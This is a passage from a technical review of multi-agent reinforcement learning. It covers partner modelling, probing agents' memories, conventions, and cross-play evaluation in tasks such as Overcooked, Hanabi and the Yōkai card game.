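The doorway failure should be less of a problem for independent learners, because they can learn different habits without modelling each other. Suppose two Q-learners each choose to go or wait, and both get a reward of 1 if exactly one goes. All their values start at zero, and both wait unless they are exploring. If each explores by going 5% of the time, exactly one goes on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of attempts. After the first success, the agent that went has a higher value for going, and the other has a higher value for waiting. From then on, the first usually goes and the other usually waits.

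This fails if the agents share a table and see the same thing. The same success then raises the shared values of going and waiting equally, so the agents again make the same choice. Agents with shared weights therefore need an observation that tells them apart, such as which side of the doorway they are on. The pairs of adaptive agents suggest that the problem could also return for separate learners if their designers add a fixed rule for responding to predictions. Some randomness in that response should help.

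Mismatched orders probably carry over to reinforcement learners less than identical agents do, because a reinforcement learner has no fixed order and repeats whatever earned reward with its partner. When Mu and colleagues' adaptive agents played Overcooked with an agent trained by reinforcement learning, they gave most of the weight to order 0 (80% in one version and 55% in the other). If that is typical, a first-order model would best match that partner, and a second-order model would be a serious mistake.

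Independent learners should also gain from modelling their partners, since duplicated work wastes steps however an agent chooses its moves, but their gains are likely to be smaller than the planners'. A plain planner makes the same mistake in every episode, whereas an independent learner's values already reflect how often its partner gets to a subtask first. In Wang and colleagues' terms, training supplies a good prior, and the prior helped more than the updating. A partner model is therefore useful mainly when no habit is enough, such as in a team of three or with a recipe that has several possible orders.

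A learner also has to learn the subtasks before it can divide them up. When Wang and colleagues tried Q-learning and DQN on whole recipes, neither succeeded within their computing budget.

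## Partner models that form without being built in

If a partner's goal or skill affects the reward, a recurrent policy gets more reward by tracking it, so training can produce a partner model that nobody designed. Such a model is hard to detect because the policy's memory is a list of unlabelled numbers.

### Reading a memory with a probe

Researchers usually look for an implicit partner model with a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train on the memory of a finished agent. Suppose they want to know whether yellow's memory contains the door that red is heading for:

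1. They freeze yellow's network and play many episodes. At a chosen step in each one, they record yellow's memory state h and, later, the door red used.
2. The probe has one list of weights, wₖ, for each door k. It multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results to get a score, wₖ · h, and it predicts the door with the highest score.
3. On most of the episodes, say 80%, they adjust the weights until the predictions are as good as possible.
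4. They measure the probe's accuracy on the remaining episodes.

High accuracy means that a weighted sum can extract red's door from yellow's memory. But a probe can also do well for reasons unrelated to what the network learned, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews ways to rule these out. One is to probe an untrained copy of the network, because even random features preserve a good deal of information about the input. Another is to shuffle the labels, because a probe that still scores well has memorised its examples.

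Even a well-controlled probe doesn't show that the policy uses what the probe finds. For example, yellow's memory might hold two numbers, one that is +1 when red is heading left and −1 when red is heading right, and one that counts steps. If the layer that chooses yellow's actions gives the first number a weight of zero, a probe can still read red's direction perfectly, but that number has no effect on what yellow does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that such information can be left over from earlier processing. A network can also use information that probes mostly miss. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes parts of object-counting image networks that changed the answer when the researchers replaced them, although probes recovered little about the count from those parts.

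A stronger test is to change the memory and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, using a single agent playing Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, on an 8-by-8 grid. Their probes predicted the agent's future moves far better from its memory than from its raw observations. They then added the probes' weight vectors to the memory to make the agent take a longer route than it would normally choose. In the last layer, this worked in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random vectors of similar size. Making the agent push a box along a longer route worked in 80.6% of attempts, compared with 4.1% for random vectors.

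The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* describes a small, informal attempt to repeat this with two agents on a 9-by-7 grid with three corridors. By step five, a probe on one agent's memory predicted its partner's corridor with a score of 0.903, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about a third. Yet adding the probe's vectors to the memory hardly changed what the agent did next. The probe may have found a direction that the policy doesn't use. The agents also shared weights, so the author warns that the result may not reflect inference from watching the partner.

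### Fast and slow cooks

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, asked whether a partner model forms from task reward alone. They trained a recurrent PPO agent, with no prediction task or other auxiliary loss, in five Overcooked kitchens no larger than 5 by 5 tiles. The work had two subtasks, preparing ingredients and serving soup, and partners differed in how quickly they could do each. The agent had an unusual action that set which subtask its partner worked on, so choosing well depended on knowing the partner's strengths.

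The delay between a partner's actions set its speed. Mon-Williams and colleagues drew the delay for each subtask from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 steps in training, and from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 steps in testing. Most of the test partners were therefore new, although delays of 2 and 3 steps appeared in both sets.

Three comparison agents each lacked one ingredient:

- A reactive agent had no memory.
- A single-partner agent had memory but trained with only one partner.
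- A non-influential agent had memory and trained with the full range of partners, but could not choose their subtasks.

The performance test covered eight combinations of partner speeds in each kitchen, with ten random seeds. Overall, the main agent delivered more soup than the reactive agent and the single-partner agent. It also got partners to spend more of their time on the subtasks they did faster. Memory helped in this test, where the partner's speed was hidden and affected the best decision, but it did not reliably help in any Overcooked kitchen in the audit of common benchmarks.

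Mon-Williams and colleagues trained each agent five times per kitchen and tested just the best run. The ten seeds varied only the episodes, so the results don't show how often training produces an agent that adapts to its partner.

The probes used memory states recorded with 46 partners in each kitchen, over 20 episodes per partner. At the start of an episode, a probe for the partner's speed did no better than one trained on random numbers. Accuracy then rose for all three recurrent agents. It was highest for the main agent and lowest for the non-influential one, below even the agent that had trained with only one partner.

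Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that partner models form when an agent can influence what its partner does. This fits the requirement that a partner's hidden state must change the agent's best action. However, the non-influential agent's memory may have held less information about its partner because the agent had observed less. The main agent could try its partner on both subtasks early in an episode, while the non-influential agent's partner apparently changed subtask only once, halfway through. Until then, the non-influential agent had little evidence about one of the two speeds.

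The single-partner agent also suggests that the probes may detect more than learned partner models. It had no reason to learn to tell partners apart, yet its memory contained information about their speeds. A slow partner stands still more often, and any network that accumulates observations will probably carry some trace of that. Probing an untrained network, or the observations themselves, would have shown how much of the accuracy came from such traces, which using random numbers as input can't do.

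The probe may also have relied on the identities of individual partners. Its test episodes were new but had the same 46 partners as its training episodes. A linear probe reading the 128 numbers in the agent's memory has enough weights to attach almost any set of labels to 46 distinct partners. Retraining the probe with the speeds shuffled among the partners would have tested this. Two-dimensional maps of the memory states showed a good deal of structure when coloured by the partner's relative speed, which suggests that the agent had learned more than its partners' identities.

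The way the agent assigned subtasks is good evidence that its behaviour depended on the partner's speed. But Mon-Williams and colleagues did not alter the agent's memory to see whether its choices changed, so the policy may have relied on something other than what the probes decoded. A rule such as "switch the partner's subtask if nothing has happened for a while" could produce some of the same behaviour.

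### New partners and blind cooks

A further experiment changed the partner partway through some episodes. In training, this happened at a random point in half of the episodes. In the test, a partner that was fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving was replaced at step 300 of 600 by one with the opposite strengths. The rate of soup delivery recovered after the change in all three kitchens tested. The agent moved its new partner mostly to serving, and its memory states came to resemble those from episodes with that kind of partner throughout.

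Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained "blind" agents that observed only their own position, the direction they faced and what they were holding. Their partners only prepared ingredients, and differed in how often they acted at random. With six new partners in each kitchen, the blind recurrent agents delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with a single partner and 1.08 for reactive agents. The test partners acted at random either at most 10% or at least 90% of the time, so the agents only had to distinguish very good partners from very bad ones. The agents could not assign subtasks to their partners, so direct control over a partner isn't necessary for adapting to it, as long as the agent can change its own share of the work.

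The agent's own speed also mattered. An agent much faster than the speed Mon-Williams and colleagues chose learned a policy that didn't depend on its partner, while a slower one struggled to learn the task. Agents may have little reason to model others when they are capable and the kitchen is easy.

These agents learned much as independent learners do, but their partners were frozen networks, so two learners never had to adapt to each other. Adapting to the change at step 300 is easier than adapting to a partner that is still learning, because both partners had fixed abilities of a kind the agent had encountered in training.

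An agent with memory can learn to work out whom it is playing if it trains against varied opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments of *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, an agent trained only against randomly chosen fixed strategies learned to identify its opponent's strategy and settle on the best reply within a single 100-round game. But learners that trained only with each other ended up defecting, and the researchers argue that these learners had no incentive to learn to infer an opponent's strategy because their opponents weren't varied.

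When two independent learners train together on a grid, each usually has only that one partner. The partner's habits may settle before the learner needs to infer them, so an implicit model of the partner is less likely to form.

### Intentions in a network without memory

Agents may not need memory to represent what their partners intend. *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (*Stats*, 2022) examines three agents trained with MADDPG to cover three landmarks on an open plane. Training was centralised, and the policies were reactive, meaning they had no memory of earlier observations.

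For each of the 25 steps in an episode, the researchers trained a separate probe to predict which landmark each of the other agents would end up covering. Probes on the first hidden layer of an agent's network were right 55% to 80% of the time, and their accuracy generally rose over the episode. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, and probes on the raw observations or the agent's actions did only slightly better than that. The observations already contained all the relevant positions, so the network had rearranged them into a form from which a weighted sum could predict the landmark. Probes on the second hidden layer, which is closer to the choice of action, were less accurate.

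Much of the probes' accuracy may come from the distances between agents and landmarks. The probes beat chance at the first step, before any agent's movement had shown where it was going, and the researchers suggest that the network predicts each agent will go to the nearest landmark. That prediction would be useful, but it would not require inferring an intention from behaviour.

Habits can inflate a probe's accuracy even more. Under ordinary MADDPG, the agents developed favourite landmarks, and in one run an agent went to the same landmark in 99% of episodes. A probe could predict that agent's choice almost perfectly by always giving the same answer. The main results therefore come from agents that saw the others in a different order in each episode, which weakened these preferences. A team of one ordinary MADDPG agent and two partners that always went to fixed landmarks covered all three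 landmarks in 31% of episodes, compared with 55% for agents that had trained together. The agents had partly learned where their usual partners go instead of how to work out where a partner is going.

### What an agent's own last action adds

Some coordination failures that seem to come from a lack of partner modelling have a simpler remedy. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2026) introduces Manitokan, a task on a 4-by-4 grid. Two agents each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn another 1 when both doors are open, which ends the episode. The first agent to use the key must therefore drop it for the other. Each agent sees only the three-by-three block of cells around it, so an agent that finds the key usually can't tell whether its partner left it there. Malenfant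 and Richards call this a hidden gift.

Nine learning methods, including IPPO, MAPPO, QMIX and a basic policy-gradient method, were each used to train agents with recurrent policies in ten runs. With every method, the trained agents ended up earning the shared reward less often than agents that acted at random, mostly because they learned not to drop the key. For four of the methods, giving agents information about whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help.

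Malenfant and Richards then gave each agent its own previous action as an extra input. The policy-gradient agents now opened both doors far more often than random agents, though their success varied widely. The other methods still failed. One previous action worked about as well as eight or sixteen, while two or four worked less well. When the researchers scrambled the order of the eight previous actions, success fell almost to zero, so the agents seem to have relied on that order.

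An agent's local history consists of its observations and actions. A recurrent network that receives only the observations has to infer each action from the observations that follow it. Adding the last action as an input supplies the missing part of the history, but no direct information about the partner.

A partner model might not have addressed the main difficulty in this task. If an agent has opened its own door and the episode is still running, its partner's door must be closed, so the agent has enough information to know that its partner needs the key. It still has to learn that dropping the key leads to a reward many steps later, and only if its partner has learned to use the key.

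Adding an explicit model of the partner's learning did not help agents that already received their own previous action as input. Malenfant and Richards compared plain policy-gradient agents with two versions of LOLA, which needs access to the partner's policy. Over all of training, the LOLA agents had a lower median success rate than the plain agents. A correction that each agent calculated from its own policy made learning more reliable, but it requires knowing which part of the reward is shared.

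These results do not clearly apply to independent learners. Malenfant and Richards describe the successful agents as decentralised, but their published settings list a joint policy network with separate critics. If the agents did share a policy, an agent that learned to leave the key would automatically have a partner that did the same. The IPPO agents had fully separate networks, and they failed even when given their previous actions. The two methods also differed in network design and learning rate, so PPO's clipping alone can't explain the failure. A single deep Q-learner never exceeded 50% success, even with one key, one door and no partner.

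### A fair baseline for an explicit model

Anyone who claims that an explicit partner model helps should compare that model with a recurrent learner that receives its own previous actions and trains with the same range of partners. LIAM's encoder, for example, receives the agent's past actions, so a baseline for LIAM should receive them too.

A better baseline can make the apparent gain from a partner model much smaller. Suppose a reactive agent completes 50% of episodes, a recurrent agent 68%, a recurrent agent that also receives its previous action as input 77%, and an agent with an explicit partner model 80%. The agent with the partner model scores 30 points higher than the reactive agent, but only 3 points higher than the best agent without one. If completion rates vary by 8 points between training runs, detecting a 3-point gain takes about 110 runs per method.

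Researchers should also probe the baseline's memory for the partner's goal. If the probe can predict the goal, and changing that part of the memory changes the baseline's actions, an explicit model of the goal can add little, and any gain probably comes from something else, such as more stable training. If the memory contains the goal but the policy doesn't use it, an explicit model could still help by presenting the goal in a usable form. To check, researchers could feed the probe's prediction into the baseline's policy and continue training. If the baseline caught up with the agent that has an explicit model, it had already inferred the goal but its policy couldn't access it.

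Accuracy alone does not show whether either kind of model will help a team. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) tested systems that act on inferences about their teammates. In a task-assignment game, a rule that accepted only sufficiently accurate models rejected helpful ones in 33 of 35 combinations of model and penalty for mistakes, because the models rarely made the harmful kind of error. In Hanabi, the same kind of rule approved models that made the team worse, partly because several players misread a teammate in the same way. If two agents each misread a third agent 20% of the time, both are wrong 4% of the time when their errors are independent, but 20% when they always make the same errors. Agents that share a network or a hand-built partner model are especially likely to make the same mistakes, and measuring each agent's accuracy separately would not reveal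 this.

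## Whether the gains hold with unfamiliar partners

In most experiments so far, researchers tested agents with their training partners. These agents may have memorised their partners' habits. A partner model can make this worse, as it seems to have done in Ruhdorfer's Overcooked experiments.

### Always pass on the left

Suppose red and yellow approach each other along a corridor two cells wide. If both keep to their own left, or both to their own right, they end up in different lanes and pass. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they meet in the same lane and neither gets through.

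Two independent learners that train together settle on whichever of these rules happens to succeed first. Either rule gives them a perfect completion rate. Researchers call such a rule a convention. It works only because the partner follows it too, and nothing in the task favours it over the alternative.

When red from a training run that settled on left is paired with yellow from a run that settled on right, they block each other every time. If half of all runs settle on each rule, pairs from different runs succeed 50% of the time, no better than agents that pick a lane at random.

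Testing agents with the partners they trained with is called self-play, and testing them with partners from separate runs is called cross-play. For runs A and B of a two-agent task, the cross-play score is

J_XP(A, B) = ½ [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ]

where J is the average return and A₁ is the agent that run A trained for the first position. Researchers average this score over many pairs of runs.

When two agents must take different lanes, one that has memorised its partner's lane does well with the partner it trained with (self-play) but fails with the half of unfamiliar partners (cross-play) that choose the other lane. If it instead watches which way its partner is drifting and takes the opposite lane, it does well with partners that choose either lane. The gap between self-play and cross-play scores therefore shows how much a team relied on its members' particular habits.

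A small gap doesn't prove that agents model each other, though. If the corridor had an arrow painted on the floor, agents from every run might learn to follow it, and they would then coordinate perfectly in cross-play without any partner model.

Conventions can matter even more in larger teams. In the grid task of McDonald and colleagues, agents that couldn't see each other learned to go to fixed targets. If four such agents came from different runs, and each one's fixed target was a random one of the four, they would cover all the targets with probability 4!/4⁴, or 9.4%.

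### Training without arbitrary conventions

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) uses a small game that resembles the corridor with a slow but safe side passage added. Two agents earn 2 if they follow the same rule and lose 2 if they follow opposite rules. If either takes the side passage, they earn 1. The best self-play teams always earn 2, but mixing agents across these teams gives an average of 0. Agents that always take the side passage earn 1 with any partner.

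Three methods try to find policies of this safer kind.

**Other-Play** gives each agent its own randomly transformed view of the task in every training episode. In the corridor, it would mirror each agent's view half the time, so a pair that always kept left would clash in half its episodes and average 0. The side passage would then be the better choice. The designers have to supply the transformations, as acknowledged in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020).

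**High-Entropy IPPO** is IPPO with an unusually large bonus for keeping action probabilities spread out, which discourages agents from committing to a convention early. After training, each agent takes its most probable action. Forkel and colleagues prove that a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy when policies are stored as tables and trained with exact gradients.

**Off-Belief Learning** controls what an agent infers from its partner's past actions. At level 1, the agent interprets those actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, but expects the partner to play sensibly in future. At level 2, it interprets them as the choices of a level-1 agent, and so on.

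Off-Belief Learning (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) is the only one of the three that involves explicit reasoning about a partner. In the paper's Hanabi example, a level-1 agent whose partner says that a card is green learns only that it is green, while agents with a convention might also take the hint to mean that the card is safe to play. On a grid, a level-1 agent that saw its partner turn away from an exit would learn only where the partner had gone, while a level-2 agent could infer that the partner knew the exit was blocked.

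In two-player Hanabi, however, IPPO without a partner model worked at least as well as Off-Belief Learning. When Forkel and colleagues raised IPPO's entropy bonus from 0.01 to 0.05, its average cross-play score rose from 15.45 to 24.45 out of 25, while self-play barely changed (24.51 against 24.48). Their version of Off-Belief Learning scored 24.30 in cross-play. Anyone testing a partner model with unfamiliar partners should therefore tune this bonus in the baseline first.

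### Moving cards in Yōkai

In *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) tested all three methods on a cooperative card game played on a grid. In the main version, two players must arrange nine face-down cards into three groups by colour. On each turn, a player peeks at two cards, moves one, and then either reveals a hint card or places one already revealed.

Most hints show two colours, so they are ambiguous, and players may place them on cards of a different colour. A player can see which cards its partner peeks at but has to work out their colours from what the partner does next. Suppose the yellow player knows that one card is blue. The red player peeks at that card and another, then puts them side by side. The yellow player can infer that the other card is blue too, without using a turn to peek at it.

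Instead of peeking, a player can end the game. If the cards are grouped by colour, the team earns 5 points for every hint still face down, 2 for every hint revealed but not placed, and 1 for every hint placed correctly. It loses 1 point for every hint placed wrongly. With four hint cards, a team that wins after placing them all correctly earns 4 points. A team that wins after six turns, with one hint face down and three placed correctly, earns 8. Ending the game before the cards are grouped by colour loses it.

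Ruhdorfer and colleagues therefore report successful early endings, the share of games that a team ends early and wins. They treat this as a sign of how well players infer what they haven't seen.

The table shows averages over 12 training runs per method. To separate coordination from memory, the researchers let agents keep seeing the colours of cards they had already looked at. For Off-Belief Learning, the table shows the level 4 result, which had the best cross-play score of the five levels.

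| Method | Score, self-play | Score, cross-play | Successful early endings, self-play | Successful early endings, cross-play | Early endings that won, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 7.5 | 1.6 | 89% | 18% | 50% |
| High-Entropy IPPO | 7.5 | 4.1 | 95% | 50% | 69% |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 84% | 63% | 83% |
| Off-Belief Learning | 4.5 | 2.8 | 77% | 53% | 78% |

Ordinary IPPO agents lost almost four fifths of their score when they played with unfamiliar partners. They ended fewer games early, and half of those early endings were mistakes. For comparison, five people who played 25 games in pairs, with no help remembering the cards, averaged a score of 5.7.

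The ranking also differs from the one in Hanabi, where High-Entropy IPPO came first, then Off-Belief Learning, then Other-Play. In Yōkai, Other-Play came first and Off-Belief Learning last. The change in first place is uncertain, because Other-Play led High-Entropy IPPO by 0.7 points, less than the standard error of the difference (about 0.8). Its lead over Off-Belief Learning is much clearer, at 2.0 points with a standard error of about 0.3.

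Deeper reasoning about partners did little to improve cross-play. From level 1 to level 5 of Off-Belief Learning, the self-play score rose from 4.0 to 4.8, while the cross-play score stayed between 2.1 and 2.8. Ruhdorfer and colleagues do not explain why. The method depends on a learned model of what hidden cards are likely to be, which is harder to train when hints can mislead.

In another of their experiments, cross-play scores averaged 2.1 when Other-Play scrambled only the colours and 4.8 when it only rotated the grid, as high as when it did both. The most damaging conventions were apparently about where to put things, such as always collecting a colour in the same corner. Independent learners on any symmetrical grid could form similar habits.

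Ruhdorfer and colleagues also trained linear probes to read the colour of each card from an agent's memory. Accuracy was above chance in self-play and lower in cross-play, which they interpret as weaker beliefs with unfamiliar partners. But they trained the probes only on self-play games. Cross-play probably produces memory states unlike those in the training data, so a probe could fail even if the memory still held the information. Retraining the probes on cross-play games would help to show whether the information is still there. The probes also measure only beliefs about cards and don't test whether the agent represents what its partner believes.

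These gaps are avoidable in Yōkai. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write policies as ordinary programs. The models had up to two hours per program and got feedback only from self-play games. Programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote in separate sessions averaged 7.3 in cross-play, close to their self-play score of 7.5. Without help remembering cards, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 6.9, above the human players.

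Some of the programs model how the partner will respond and change their approach when the partner departs from a convention. But every session started from the same trained language model, so the programs may agree partly because that model tends to write the same moves into them. Independent learners that start from random weights don't share this background.

### Strangers from a different method

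Agents from separate runs of one method are only mildly unfamiliar, since they differ in nothing but their random seed. Chirra and colleagues also paired Hanabi agents with bots trained on human games and with a hand-written bot that follows conventions popular among human players:

| Method | Separate runs of the same method | Bots trained on human games | Bot with human conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
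| IPPO | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| High-Entropy IPPO | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |

Agents from different High-Entropy IPPO runs play almost perfectly together because they learned compatible policies, but they did worse than ordinary IPPO agents when paired with bots trained on human games. Off-Belief Learning did much better with these bots, possibly because it interprets a partner's actions more carefully. However, a different implementation, trained to level 6, scored only 14.92.

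None of the three methods coped with the bot that follows human conventions. An agent can't infer from the rules of Hanabi what a group of people has agreed a hint means, so it has to be told or learn by watching.

### Picking a strategy to suit the partner

An agent can also prepare for several conventions and work out which one its partner follows. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, do this in Overcooked:

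1. They train ten pairs of cooks with different random bonuses, so that the pairs develop different habits.
2. They group pairs that work well together. The similarity of two pairs is their cross-play score divided by the average of their self-play scores. In the corridor, two pairs that keep left would have a similarity of 1, and a pair that keeps left would have a similarity of 0 with one that keeps right.
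3. They train one specialist policy to work with each group.
4. They train a recurrent network for each group to predict a cook's next task, such as picking up an onion, and a general network on all the groups together.

With a new partner, the agent compares the predictions of each group's network with those of the general network, adding up the differences over the episode so far. It then uses the specialist for the group whose predictions match most closely. It chooses again at every step, so it can switch if its first guess was wrong.

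Ni and colleagues tested the method with ten new partners in seven kitchens. A single policy trained with the whole pool outscored it in one kitchen when agents could see everything, and in none when they could not. Scores fell when the researchers removed the grouping or the selection step, so the specialists alone don't account for the gain.

The method's lead over the single policy also grew as Ni and colleagues increased the pool from 5 to 75 partners in the hardest kitchen. A single policy has to learn both how to recognise each kind of partner and how to respond, and it may end up with behaviour that works only tolerably with all of them.

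The agent may not have needed to infer its partner's intentions, because predicting the partner's next button press worked nearly as well as predicting its next task. Another method for choosing between specialists uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of the partner. It matched the choices of the partner's original teammate more often but scored lower on average. If the single policy, a DQN, has no memory, that may also explain some of the difference.

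The new partners were not very different from those in the pool either. Ni and colleagues trained them by the same centralised method, but with different random bonuses, and the partners did not learn during the test. Like the agents that adapted to fast and slow cooks, an independent learner would need access to a varied pool of partners before it could use this approach.

### Showing an agent where its partner is looking

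Agents may not need to infer anything if they can see what their partner is attending to. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) test this in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a method called MATE. Each agent's network produces an attention map showing how much weight it gives each part of the image. At every step, the agent also receives its partner's previous map as input.

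An auxiliary loss trains the agent to direct its own attention towards objects that its partner will soon attend to:

L = −Σ q(e) log p(e)

Here p(e) is the share of the agent's attention on object e, and q(e) is larger the sooner the partner attends to that object. With a discount of 0.9 per step, an apple the partner is looking at now gets a weight of 1, and an apple it will look at in two steps gets 0.81. Scaled to add to 1, the weights become 0.55 and 0.45. MATE also uses Other-Play's transformed views, so agents can't rely on fixed colours or positions.

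Benintendi and colleagues began with a game in which two agents must choose the same card out of five, so guessing succeeds 20% of the time. IPPO agents always matched in self-play but matched only at chance in cross-play. Other-Play agents matched at chance in both because they had no convention or other basis for choosing the same card. MATE agents matched 87% of the time in self-play and 82% in cross-play. Removing the partner's map, the auxiliary loss or the transformed views reduced cross-play to chance.

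This comparison favours MATE because only its agents could exchange information. A fairer control would let Other-Play agents see which card their partner last pointed to.

The next test was level-based foraging on a 12-by-12 grid, with eight apples that both agents had to collect together. MATE scored 0.460 in self-play and 0.446 in cross-play, compared with 0.356 and 0.229 for IPPO. Other-Play and High-Entropy IPPO also scored lower than MATE. Both agents could see the whole grid, so the difficulty was agreeing on the next apple within 50 steps. An agent could resolve this directly from its partner's attention, so modelling the partner's beliefs would have added little.

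In OvercookedV2, only one agent can see the recipe, so the other has to infer it. Here the benefit of MATE is less certain:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Standard error, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 167.6 | 104.2 | 17.8 |
| Other-Play | not given | 116.8 | 10.9 |
| High-Entropy IPPO | not given | 125.3 | 14.4 |
| MATE | 143.3 | 132.2 | 3.0 |

MATE leads Other-Play by about 1.4 standard errors and High-Entropy IPPO by about half a standard error. The agents' views overlapped for only 262 of the 400 steps, so they often could not share attention. Centring each agent's view on that agent may have mattered more. Other-Play had scored 47 in earlier work on this kitchen, and Benintendi and colleagues attribute their much higher result to this change in the input, which removed conventions tied to fixed positions.

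Using a partner's attention map takes little computation, but the map is not always available. The partner has to run a network that produces it and share it at every step, which amounts to communication. Both agents also share one network in training, and MATE needs a detector that identifies the relevant objects. Strictly independent learners would have to estimate a partner's focus from its movements, which is a form of partner modelling. Benintendi and colleagues did not compare MATE with an agent that infers its partner's goal or beliefs, so their results don't show which would work better when both are possible.
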